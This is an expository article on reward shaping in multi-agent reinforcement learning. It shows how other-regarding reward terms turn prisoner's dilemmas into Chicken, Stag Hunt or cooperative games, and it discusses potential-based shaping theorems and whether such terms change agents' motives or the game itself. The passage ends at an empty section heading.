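# Agent motivation and game structure in reward-shaped multi-agent learning

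## Social dilemmas, learning agents and two explanations of restraint

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents act in a shared environment and learn by trial and error. Each agent receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. When agents draw on the same resources, they often take as much as they can until the resources run out, which leaves them all worse off. A common remedy is to add a term to each agent's reward that depends on how the other agents fare. Some researchers say this gives the agents social motives. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a motive and what counts as part of the situation, and both ideas come from older work on games.

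### Four payoffs and four games

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, though all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example has two players who each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S.

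*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) lists the conditions under which these four payoffs make a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be worth more than mutual defection (R > P), more than the sucker's payoff (R > S), and more than an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited (2R > T + S). Players must also have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed or fear. Greed is present if T > R, because a player then gains by defecting on a cooperator. Fear is present if P > S, because a player who faces a defector then does better to defect as well.

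The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear. If a game has neither, cooperating is better whatever the other player does (it "dominates"), so there is no dilemma.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (T, R, P, S) | Best response to a cooperator | Best response to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4, 3, 1, 0 | Defect | Defect |
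| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4, 3, 0, 1 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 4 for R; 3, 1, 0 for T, P, S | Cooperate | Defect |
| Cooperation dominates | R > T and S > P | 2, 3, 1, 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The numbers for the three dilemmas come from Leibo and colleagues. The fourth example is the prisoner's dilemma with T lowered to 2 and S raised to 2.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Stag Hunt has one equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which both defect. Two players who are defecting in Stag Hunt would both gain by switching to cooperation if each were sure the other would do the same. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who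 is certain the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. Chicken has equilibria in which one player defects and the other gives way. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the same conditions with a separate set of payoffs for each player, so the players need not have equal stakes.

### Games played over many steps

Players in matrix games like these choose once, but people who share a fishery or maintain an irrigation system choose repeatedly, and their actions change the state of the resource. The usual model for this is the Markov game, which Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, describe as a combination of a matrix game and a one-agent decision problem with changing states. At every step the agents act simultaneously, and their joint action and the current state determine each agent's reward and the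 probability of each possible next state. The extrinsic reward is the reward that the environment's rules assign before a designer adds anything.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The policy's worth to agent $i$ is the expected total

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the joint action, $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

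A single step in a Markov game, such as turning left, is neither cooperation nor defection, so Leibo and colleagues apply those labels to whole policies. They pair cooperating and defecting policies in every combination and enter the long-run totals in the T, R, P, S table. If the totals satisfy the inequalities, the game is a social dilemma. The table becomes unwieldy for larger groups, so *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) plots what a cooperator and a defector would each earn as the number of other cooperators rises.

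### How reward shapes a policy

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, divide learning algorithms into two families. Value-based methods estimate how much total reward will follow each action and then favour the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, the best-known of them, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, arrives in state $s'$, and corrects its estimate $Q$ by a small step $\eta$:

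$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Suppose the estimate for eating an apple is 2, the apple yields a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the next state is 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate rises to about 2.2, and the agent becomes a little more likely to choose eating when it next compares actions. Policy-based methods directly raise the probability of actions that tend to be followed by high total rewards, without comparing estimates. In both families, only the reward marks an outcome as good or bad. Agents often learn independently, and each treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because the others are learning too.

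A designer can intervene by adding a term to the reward, a technique known as reward shaping. The learning algorithm stays as it was and simply receives a different number:

$$u_i = r_i + F_i$$

Here $F_i$ is the added term and $u_i$ is the training reward, the total that the algorithm maximises. If $F_i$ depends on what other agents receive, it is an other-regarding term. Suppose it gives an agent half of its neighbour's reward. When the neighbour eats an apple and the agent eats nothing, the update uses 0.5 instead of 0. Over many such steps, actions that leave apples for the neighbour get higher value estimates.

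Shaping was originally meant to speed up learning when the real reward comes late, as in a football game where only goals are rewarded. But the learner may become good at collecting the added reward and bad at the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to added rewards that lack the form $F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. When rewards of this form are added up over an episode with discounting, the terms cancel in pairs until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state and not on anything the agent does. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

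Lu and colleagues proved that the result also holds for Markov games, where adding terms of this form does not change the Nash equilibria. They also proved a converse. For any term without this form, there are some rules and rewards under which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original. Other-regarding terms generally lack this form because they depend on who received what, not just on a difference between two states. A designer who adds one to a social dilemma hopes to change the equilibria.

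### Commons Harvest and Cleanup

This research repeatedly uses two small video games, which Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) call standard benchmarks in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. In both, agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect.

In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches, and an eaten apple can grow back only if others remain nearby. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which describes a widely used suite of test environments, gives the probability per step that an apple regrows in an empty spot: 0.025 if at least three apples are within a radius of two squares, 0.005 if two are, 0.001 if one is, and 0 if none are. If the number of nearby apples stays at three or more, two, or one, regrowth takes an average of 40, 200, or 1,000 steps respectively, in a game that typically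 lasts one or two thousand. A patch with no apples left stays empty for the rest of the episode.

Restraint means forgoing an available gain that would come at others' expense. Here it means leaving apples uneaten when few remain in a patch, especially the last one. A lone agent has no reason to take the last apple until the episode is nearly over, because it will get everything that grows back. When there are other agents, they may take any apple it leaves. Willis and colleagues point to an underlying imbalance, in which the harvester gets the whole benefit of an apple while all the agents share the loss from slower regrowth.

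In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard, and their growth depends on a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river and slows the apples' growth, which stops altogether once pollution reaches 40% in the version that Willis and colleagues use. Hughes and colleagues start each episode just past the stopping point, so no agent can eat until one cleans the river. Cleaning works only at close range, so an agent must leave the orchard to do it, and the others can eat the apples that result. Under the default settings for seven players, pollution rises faster than one agent can remove it, so more than one must clean.

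Hughes and colleagues class Commons Harvest, which they call Harvest, as a commons dilemma and Cleanup as a public goods dilemma. An agent cooperates in Cleanup by contributing, an act that gives up some of its own reward and that an observer can count, whereas in Commons Harvest it cooperates by leaving apples unpicked. This is harder to interpret, because an agent that has never learned to harvest well also leaves apples unpicked. To check that Commons Harvest is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues needed agents that were certain to cooperate, so they altered the environment to stop some agents from gathering apples in sparse areas. Those agents left the apples there only because they could not gather them, which is not restraint in the sense above.

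### Caring about others, or a situation that makes restraint pay

If a group of agents has learned to leave the last apple in every patch, there are two possible explanations. One is that the agents care about each other. Each has a motive, a disposition to favour some outcomes over others that it carries from one situation to another, and it gives a low rank to outcomes in which its neighbours go hungry. The other is that the structure of the situation makes restraint rewarding. Structure means the features that would stay the same if different agents replaced these ones: the available actions, how states change, who knows what, and the extrinsic rewards. The lone harvester, which spares the last apple with no concern for anyone, is the clearest case of the second explanation.

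Game structure can also cause conflict among agents whose reward has no social term. Leibo and colleagues built a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can use a beam to temporarily remove each other from play. Agents trained where apples were scarce learned to fire often, while agents with the same learning rule and plentiful apples fired less.

The distinction has a long history in the study of international politics, where it determines what to expect from a world of well-meaning states. Realism, the tradition that treats conflict and power as central to relations between states, includes both explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* recounts that Hans Morgenthau traced conflict to a motive, the human lust for power. Kenneth Waltz set human nature aside and began from anarchy, the absence of any central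 authority above states. He assumed that states want to survive, but held that under anarchy their other wants make little difference. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz argued that even if every state became democratic, none could be sure that today's friend would not be tomorrow's enemy, and that the internal excellence of states remains "a brittle basis of peace". Alexander Wendt, a critic of this view, answered that "anarchy is what states make of it". He argued that self-help and power politics come from how states see themselves and each other, and that these views can change.

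Researchers have turned to artificial agents because nobody can rerun history with kinder states or a world government. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) applied an argument from Thomas Hobbes to reinforcement learning. Hobbes argued that distrust makes striking first rational until an authority exists that can reward and punish. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), agents built on language models initially owed obedience to no one, faced scarcity and could rob one another. In each of the four runs in one set, all the agents eventually submitted to a single ruler.

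Chupilkin (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each round, agents running on four commercial language models chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. Attacks occurred in 65% of two-agent games, 81.3% of three-agent games, and 42.5% of games in which the agents could exchange public messages. The program stopped games at ten rounds in every condition, but when Chupilkin told the agents this, every game ended in an attack. These are effects of structure, but they do not establish that wants are irrelevant, because Chupilkin gave every agent the same ranking of outcomes and never varied it. The models also differed widely in how often they attacked in the baseline game, although its structure was the same for all of them.

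An other-regarding term in the reward appears to change what the agents want. Suppose that agents trained on extrinsic reward alone strip the patches in Commons Harvest, while agents trained with such a term leave the last apples standing. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) describes a term of this kind as an intrinsic motivation given to the agents. Lu and colleagues, whose theorem covers any term that a designer adds to the reward, write the result as a transformed game. The apples grow as before and the learning algorithm is the same; only the number that the algorithm maximises is different. If that number belongs to the agents, they showed restraint because their motives changed, while the situation stayed the same. If it belongs to the game, the agents maximised their payoff as before and left the apples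 because the payoffs had changed.

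## How an other-regarding reward turns one game into another

The prisoner's dilemma has only four payoffs, so it is easy to calculate what an other-regarding term does to it. Suppose a designer trains both players on a mixture of the two extrinsic rewards:

$$u_i = (1-\alpha)\,r_i + \alpha\,r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is a player's own extrinsic reward and $r_j$ is the other player's. The concern weight $\alpha$ is the share of the training reward that comes from the other player, so 0 is selfish and 0.5 is equal concern. The material game has the extrinsic rewards as its payoffs, and the effective game has the same rules but with the training rewards as payoffs.

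### Two prisoner's dilemmas

Players who make the same choice receive the same extrinsic reward, and a mixture of two equal numbers is that number again. R and P therefore stay as they are, and only T and S move:

$$T' = T - \alpha(T-S), \qquad S' = S + \alpha(T-S)$$

As $\alpha$ rises, the temptation falls and the sucker's payoff rises by the same amount, until they meet at $\alpha = 0.5$.

In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a selfish player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and 1 by defecting on a defector (1 instead of 0). With $\alpha = 0.3$, T becomes 3.5 and S becomes 1.5. Defecting is still better against a cooperator (greed), but it is no longer better against a defector (fear), so the effective game is Chicken. With $\alpha = 0.5$, T and S are both 2.5, and cooperation is better whatever the other player does.

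In a second prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, greed and fear disappear in a different order. At $\alpha = 0.3$ greed is gone but fear remains, so the effective game is Stag Hunt.

| Material payoffs (T, R, P, S) | α | T′ and S′ | Gain from defecting on a cooperator | Gain from defecting on a defector | Effective game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 5 and 0 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
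| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.3 | 3.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Chicken |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Cooperation dominates |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 0 | 5 and 0 | 1 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 0.1 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 0.3 | 3.5 and 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Stag Hunt |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Stag Hunt |
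| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 and 3.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | Cooperation dominates |

The general rule follows from the two gains. Substituting the new T and S gives

$$T' - R = (T-R) - \alpha(T-S), \qquad P - S' = (P-S) - \alpha(T-S)$$

Both gains shrink at the same rate, $T-S$. Greed disappears when the first reaches zero and fear when the second does:

$$\alpha_{\text{greed}} = \frac{T-R}{T-S}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{fear}} = \frac{P-S}{T-S}$$

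For the first matrix, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2. The effective game is a prisoner's dilemma when $\alpha$ is below 0.2, Chicken from 0.2 to 0.4, and a game where cooperation dominates above 0.4. At a threshold, the player is indifferent between two choices. For the second matrix, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.6, and the effective game between them is a Stag Hunt. Once $\alpha$ passes 0.4, T′ falls below P, so the payoffs no longer follow the usual Stag Hunt order, but the best responses and the two pure equilibria stay the same.

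The intermediate game depends on whether greed or fear was larger at the start. If they were equal, both vanish at the same $\alpha$. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, this happens at $\alpha = 0.25$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, T and S both become 2, which gives the earlier example of a game where cooperation dominates.

More concern for the other player does not always bring players closer to mutual cooperation. In the Chicken range of the first matrix, each pure equilibrium has one player defecting and the other cooperating. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the defector gets an extrinsic reward of 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The cooperator does not switch to defection because that would raise its own extrinsic reward by only 1 and lower the defector's by 4, and at that weight the loss counts for more. A slight increase in concern has therefore moved the players from mutual defection, which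 is equal but poor, to a very unequal outcome.

### What equal concern leaves in place

A social dilemma must satisfy 2R > T + S, which rearranges to $(T-R)/(T-S) < 1/2$. The greed threshold is therefore below 0.5, so equal concern always makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. The fear threshold is below 0.5 only if 2P < T + S, which the definition does not require.

The second matrix fails that test, since 2P is 6 and T + S is 5. When two players with equal concern both defect, each gets 3, and either would get 2.5 by switching to cooperation alone. Each player is maximising the pair's total rather than acting selfishly, but one player's switch would lower that total from 6 to 5. Only a joint switch would raise it, to 8.

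Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, discusses a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent receives the sum of both agents' original rewards. This sum is twice the equal-concern reward, so it leads to the same choices. Garrido-Merchán calls the summed-reward version "a different game with a different answer" and argues that the change may be good engineering, but that designers must report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving the original one.

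Garrido-Merchán also describes mutual cooperation as the unique equilibrium of the summed game. This is true of the first matrix, where both players get 6 if they cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. In the second matrix the corresponding sums are 8, 5 and 6, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The error does not affect the main claim, because the second game also changed: it originally had no cooperative equilibrium.

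So far both players have had the same weight. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, gives each player its own, which makes it clear that a player's best responses depend on its own weight and not on its partner's. If one player in the first matrix has a weight of 0.5 and the other a weight of 0, the first cooperates and the second defects, whatever the other player does, so their extrinsic rewards are 0 and 5.

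The formula is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Szabó and Szolnoki (2011) applied it in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* to players on a square lattice who play with their neighbours and occasionally revise their choices. They noted that a population of other-regarding players behaves exactly like a population of selfish players with an "effective payoff matrix", whose entries are the T′ and S′ above. They traced the matrix to work by Taylor and Nowak on kin and group selection, and the idea behind it to Grafen and Maynard Smith, who studied how animals behave towards relatives.

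The same algebra works in a Markov game if whole policies replace single choices. Expected rewards add, so an agent's long-run training reward is $(1-\alpha)$ times its own long-run extrinsic total plus $\alpha$ times the other agent's. If a cooperating and a defecting policy produced totals of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the thresholds would again be 0.4 and 0.2. But an agent in a Markov game has many more than two policies, so its best response under the other-regarding reward may be a policy of neither type.

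### Reward changes that leave the choices alone

Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same positive number does not change its preferences. Hashidate writes the altruistic payoff as $r_i + \lambda r_j$, without the factor $1-\alpha$. Dividing the mixture used here by $1-\alpha$ gives that expression, with $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Hashidate's cut-offs for $\lambda$ are $(T-R)/(R-S)$ and $(P-S)/(T-P)$. For the first matrix, these equal 2/3 and 1/4, which correspond to $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$.

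In a game played once, adding a term that depends only on what the others do also leaves each player's incentives unchanged. Suppose each player of the first matrix receives a bonus of 10 whenever the other cooperates. T becomes 15 and R becomes 13, while P and S stay at 1 and 0. Defecting on a cooperator still gains 2, and defecting on a defector still gains 1. One could describe these players as pleased when their partners cooperate, but they would defect exactly as before. In a Markov game, such a bonus can change an agent's incentives, because its actions change the state and so can change what the others do later.

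Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved a theorem about transformations that replace each of a player's payoffs with some function of that payoff, where the function may differ between outcomes. If such a transformation preserves the Nash equilibria of every game, it must be a positive rescaling plus terms that depend only on the other players' actions.

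If the other player's reward function is fixed, an other-regarding term adds a fixed number to each outcome. This leaves the agent's incentives unchanged only if the number does not depend on the agent's own action. In the first matrix it does, because a player who switches from defecting to cooperating raises the other's extrinsic reward from 0 to 3 if the other cooperates, and from 1 to 5 if the other defects.

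How strictly to define "the same game" is partly a choice. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) distinguishes a definition that preserves the players' preferences over pure best responses from a more demanding one that preserves their best responses to every mixture of actions. A change in payoffs can satisfy the first definition but not the second. In a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4 for R, 3 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S, a player should cooperate if it thinks the other will do so with a probability of at least 1/2. Squaring every payoff gives 16, 9, 1 and 0, which preserves the order and the two pure equilibria but lowers the required probability to 1/8.

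The choice of scale also affects the thresholds. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, have each agent add $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the other's payoff to the logarithm of its own. They chose logarithms to favour fairer divisions, since a gain then counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at

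$$\lambda = \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

For a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is about 0.26 on this scale and 0.5 on the ordinary scale. In Stag Hunt it is zero because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium.

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, design a shaping reward for several agents by learning a frequent reward that ranks whole episodes in the same order as the environment's rare reward. They argue that shaping for several agents must preserve the strategic structure of the problem, and they prove that two rewards with identical rankings give an agent the same best responses when the environment's transitions are deterministic. The squared Stag Hunt shows that this result also requires the other agents' choices to be deterministic. Squaring the payoffs keeps the ranking of outcomes but changes a player's best response when its partner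 cooperates a third of the time.

### Potential-based shaping in Markov games

In a Markov game, potential-based shaping is another safe change. If agent $i$'s extra reward is $F_i = \gamma\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$, its discounted total over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi_i(s_{t+1})-\Phi_i(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Phi_i(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi_i(s_t) = \gamma^T\Phi_i(s_T) - \Phi_i(s_0)$$

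Lu and colleagues set the potential to zero in states that end the game, which removes the $\gamma^T\Phi_i(s_T)$ term. Otherwise, an agent could gain extra reward by steering towards an ending with a high potential. In a game that never ends, discounting shrinks that term to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.

So for any combination of policies, agent $i$'s expected total in the shaped game is

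$$V_i'(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_i(s_0)$$

where $\pi_i$ is its own policy and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's. Now hold the other agents' policies fixed and let agent $i$ consider switching from one policy to another. The same number, $\Phi_i(s_0)$, comes off both totals, so the difference between them is what it was before. A switch that did not pay in the original game does not pay in the shaped one, and the reverse. The two games therefore have the same Nash equilibria.

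To prove the converse, Lu and colleagues built a game with three states. In the first state, player 1 can go to the third state directly or by way of the second, and the other players' actions make no difference. If a shaping term is not potential-based, the states can be chosen so that the extra rewards on the two routes differ. Suppose they are larger on the detour by $\Delta$, and let the extrinsic reward be $\Delta/2$ on the direct route and zero on the detour. Without shaping, player 1 does better by $\Delta/2$ to go directly. With shaping, player 1 does better by $\Delta/2$ to take the detour, so the equilibrium changes.

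Other-regarding terms can fail in the same way. In Commons Harvest, two equally long stretches of play can have the same start and end states even though a neighbour ate five apples during one and two during the other. A potential-based term gives the agent the same discounted total for both, whereas a term that depends on the neighbour's reward generally gives different totals.

### Equilibria and where learning ends up

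A game can have several equilibria, and shaping that preserves them can still change which one the learners reach. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) independently proved that shaping preserves the equilibria and showed that it is equivalent to giving a Q-learning agent different starting estimates. An agent with potential $\Phi$ behaves like an unshaped one whose initial estimate for every action in state $s$ is higher by $\Phi(s)$. Actions that lead to states with high potential look promising early on, so the agent tries them more often. The other agents learn from what it does, and the group may settle on a different equilibrium of the same game.

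In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) applied potential-based shaping to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Players could remember the previous round, which makes cooperation possible between self-interested players. In one cooperative equilibrium, both players follow a strategy called Pavlov, cooperating if they made the same choice in the previous round and defecting otherwise. Babes and colleagues calculated each state's value to a player when both follow Pavlov, and used those values as the potentials for one of two Q-learners.

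Each pair played 40,000 rounds, and the experiment had 1,000 runs. At the 25th percentile, the average reward near the end was 1.51 when neither learner had shaping and 2.25 when one did. The medians were almost identical, at about 2.78 and 2.79, so shaping mainly helped runs that would otherwise have gone badly. The shaped learner still exploited a partner that always cooperated, learning to defect and earning nearly 4 a round, just as the ordinary learner did.

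By contrast, *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) applied the $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ mixture, which changes the payoffs, to games that already had a cooperative equilibrium. In the simplest game, two agents get 2 each if they hunt a stag together. An agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does, and one that hunts alone gets a low payoff that varied between experiments.

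Suppose that hunting alone yields −2. A selfish agent should hunt if it believes its partner will hunt with probability at least 0.75. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this threshold falls to 0.375. The best reply to a hunter is still to hunt and the best reply to a forager is still to forage, so both pure equilibria remain. But an agent that is unsure of its partner is much more willing to risk hunting, and if it hunts, the partner learns that hunting is safer than it seemed. In the experiments, selfish pairs tended to settle on foraging when hunting alone was costly. Making even one agent prosocial shifted many pairs towards hunting, and helped nearly as much as making both prosocial.

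The same calculation shows that mutual defection is precarious under equal concern in the second matrix above. A player there should cooperate if the other will cooperate with probability at least $(3-5\alpha)/2$. This threshold falls from 1 at $\alpha = 0.2$, where greed disappears, to 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at equal concern, but a player should leave it if the other is at least 25% likely to cooperate. Szabó and Szolnoki found something similar on their lattice, where players sometimes chose against their own interest. When the weights were equal and such choices were rare, the population settled into the arrangement with the highest total payoff.

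The effect of a prosocial reward also depends on how the agents are connected and which game they play. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents in a network and had each play Stag Hunt with its neighbours. Making one agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt if that agent was at the centre and the other four were connected only to it, but made little difference when all five were connected to each other. In a different game, where the lowest effort by any of the five determined the benefit for all, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

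A similar contrast appeared in games on a grid. In one game, agents could pick young plants for themselves or wait until the plants matured and rewarded both agents. Having one prosocial agent helped, because early random moves often brought the agents to mature plants by accident. Having one helped little in a grid version of Stag Hunt. The stag chased the nearest agent, so that agent usually met it alone, and even a prosocial agent learned to keep away.

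### The argument against the contrast

Peysakhovich and Lerer describe their method as "modifying our agents while keeping the game constant". Garrido-Merchán says that summing the rewards produces a different game. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the two formulas differ only by a factor of two, which doesn't affect any agent's choices. Peysakhovich and Lerer disagree with Garrido-Merchán about whether the added term belongs to the agent or to the game, and no calculation with the payoffs will settle that. A sceptic may conclude, from an argument with five premises, that there is nothing to settle.

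1. Adding an other-regarding term changes the agents' best responses.
2. Payoffs are part of what makes a game the game it is, so different payoffs make a different game.
3. A payoff term can express any social motive.
4. The same term could equally be a rule of the environment.
5. The training reward is the agent's motive.

The conclusion is that the contrast between motive and structure marks no real difference.

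The first two premises imply that a designer who adds the term has replaced the game, and that the replacement affects how the agents should act. The third extends this to every social motive, so no richer form of concern would leave the game unchanged. According to the fourth, one cannot tell from the formula alone whether it describes an agent that cares about its neighbour or an environment that gives the agent part of the neighbour's apples. The fifth implies that looking inside the agent would not settle the question, because it identifies the motive with the number in dispute. If all five hold, "the agents were kinder" and "the game was different" describe the same fact.

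Premises 2 to 5 are open to challenge. Economists often distinguish material payoffs from preferences, and some motives respond to other people's intentions. A sharing rule can also bind agents who do not care about each other, and an agent may not end up wanting what its training rewarded.

Premise 1 can be checked by calculation, and it holds for the two matrices when the weight is large enough. It also holds in every prisoner's dilemma and every game of Chicken that meets the conditions for a social dilemma, where a weight above $(T-R)/(T-S)$ changes the best response to a cooperator from defection to cooperation. In a Stag Hunt with $T > P$, a weight above $(P-S)/(T-S)$ changes the best response to a defector from defection to cooperation.

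But a small enough term doesn't change the best responses in a prisoner's dilemma. With a weight of 0.1, a player of the first matrix still gains 1.5 by defecting on a cooperator and 0.5 by defecting on a defector, so it should defect whatever it believes about the other player. The same is true of the second matrix. In Stag Hunt and Chicken, even a tiny weight slightly shifts the best response to an uncertain partner, although the best response to a known action stays the same while the weight is small. If two agents always receive identical extrinsic rewards, no weight has any effect, because the mixture equals the reward each agent already received.

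The premise should therefore be that an other-regarding term can change best responses, and that in a social dilemma it will if its weight is large enough. This weaker version leaves a gap between the first two premises. At a weight of 0.1, the prisoner's dilemma has different payoffs and is therefore a different game by premise 2, but two well-trained agents would still play it exactly as selfish agents play the original.

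## Separating the material game from the players' preferences

The sceptic's premise 2 is that different payoffs make a different game. Economists mostly accept this, but they use "payoff" in different senses. In CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a payoff is what a player obtains, and the utility of a player with social preferences also depends on how others fare. In Ken Binmore's short introduction *Game Theory* (2007), the payoffs are the utilities. Two players who play for 5, 3, 1 and 0, and who each value the other's gains as much as their own, face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in the textbook's sense but not in Binmore's.

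### Form, protocol and game

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, proposed a vocabulary that separates the material game from the players' preferences. He was responding to economists who had people play games for money in the laboratory and reported that the players violated Nash equilibrium. These economists had carefully specified the rules and prizes, but had usually just assumed what the players wanted.

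Weibull builds a game in three layers. The game form, $\Phi$, is a tree of possible moves. It specifies who can move at each point, what each player knows when moving, and the probability of any chance event. A route through the tree from start to finish is a play, and $T$ is the set of all plays. The game protocol, $(\Phi, \gamma)$, adds a function $\gamma$ that assigns a material consequence to every play, such as a sum of money for each player. The game, $(\Phi, \gamma, \pi)$, adds each player's preferences as a function $\pi_i$, which assigns a number to every play so that player $i$ prefers the lottery over plays with the higher expected number.

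These numbers are assigned to plays rather than to sums of money, because a player may prefer one play to another even when both leave everyone equally rich. In Weibull's example, a person turns down money because it was stolen. Motives that respond to other people's intentions also require numbers that can differ between plays with the same monetary outcome.

His main illustration is a small bargaining game. Player A can offer player B an even split, which ends the game, or offer B 10% and keep 90%. B can accept the uneven offer or reject it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. There are therefore three possible plays, and if neither player is indifferent between any two of them, each player can rank them in six ways. This one protocol is compatible with 6 × 6 = 36 ordinal games, which are defined only by the protocol and how each player ranks the plays.

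| A's ranking, best first | B's ranking, best first | Predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 accepted, even split, 90/10 rejected | Even split, 90/10 accepted, 90/10 rejected | 90/10 accepted |
| 90/10 accepted, even split, 90/10 rejected | Even split, 90/10 rejected, 90/10 accepted | Even split |
| Even split, 90/10 accepted, 90/10 rejected | Any | Even split |

The predictions come from working backwards, first finding whether B would accept or reject each offer, then finding A's best offer given those responses. In the top row both players want only money. In the middle row A still wants money, but B would rather have nothing than accept 10%, so A offers an even split. Of the 36 games, 18 end in the even split, nine in an accepted 90/10 offer and nine in a rejected one.

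In bargaining experiments of this type, many people offer a sizeable share and many reject small ones. Early experimenters took this as evidence against the equilibrium prediction. Weibull points out that the prediction rested on five assumptions: B prefers 10% to nothing, B acts on that preference, A knows both, A prefers 90% to 50%, and A acts on its preferences and knowledge. An even split shows only that at least one of the five is false, and the first is false for many people. With the preferences in the middle row, an even split confirms the theory.

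When players' preferences depend on each other's, the same protocol may fit more than one game. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people will divide some money, either evenly or 90/10 in the divider's favour, and each wants to be fair only if the other does. Two games then fit the protocol, one in which both prefer to divide evenly and one in which both prefer to take 90%. Weibull also describes a case that may have no consistent game, in which a younger sibling always adopts the older one's ranking, while the older one always wants a different ranking from the younger. He proves that at least one consistent game exists if each player's preferences vary continuously with those of the others.

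### Given and effective matrices

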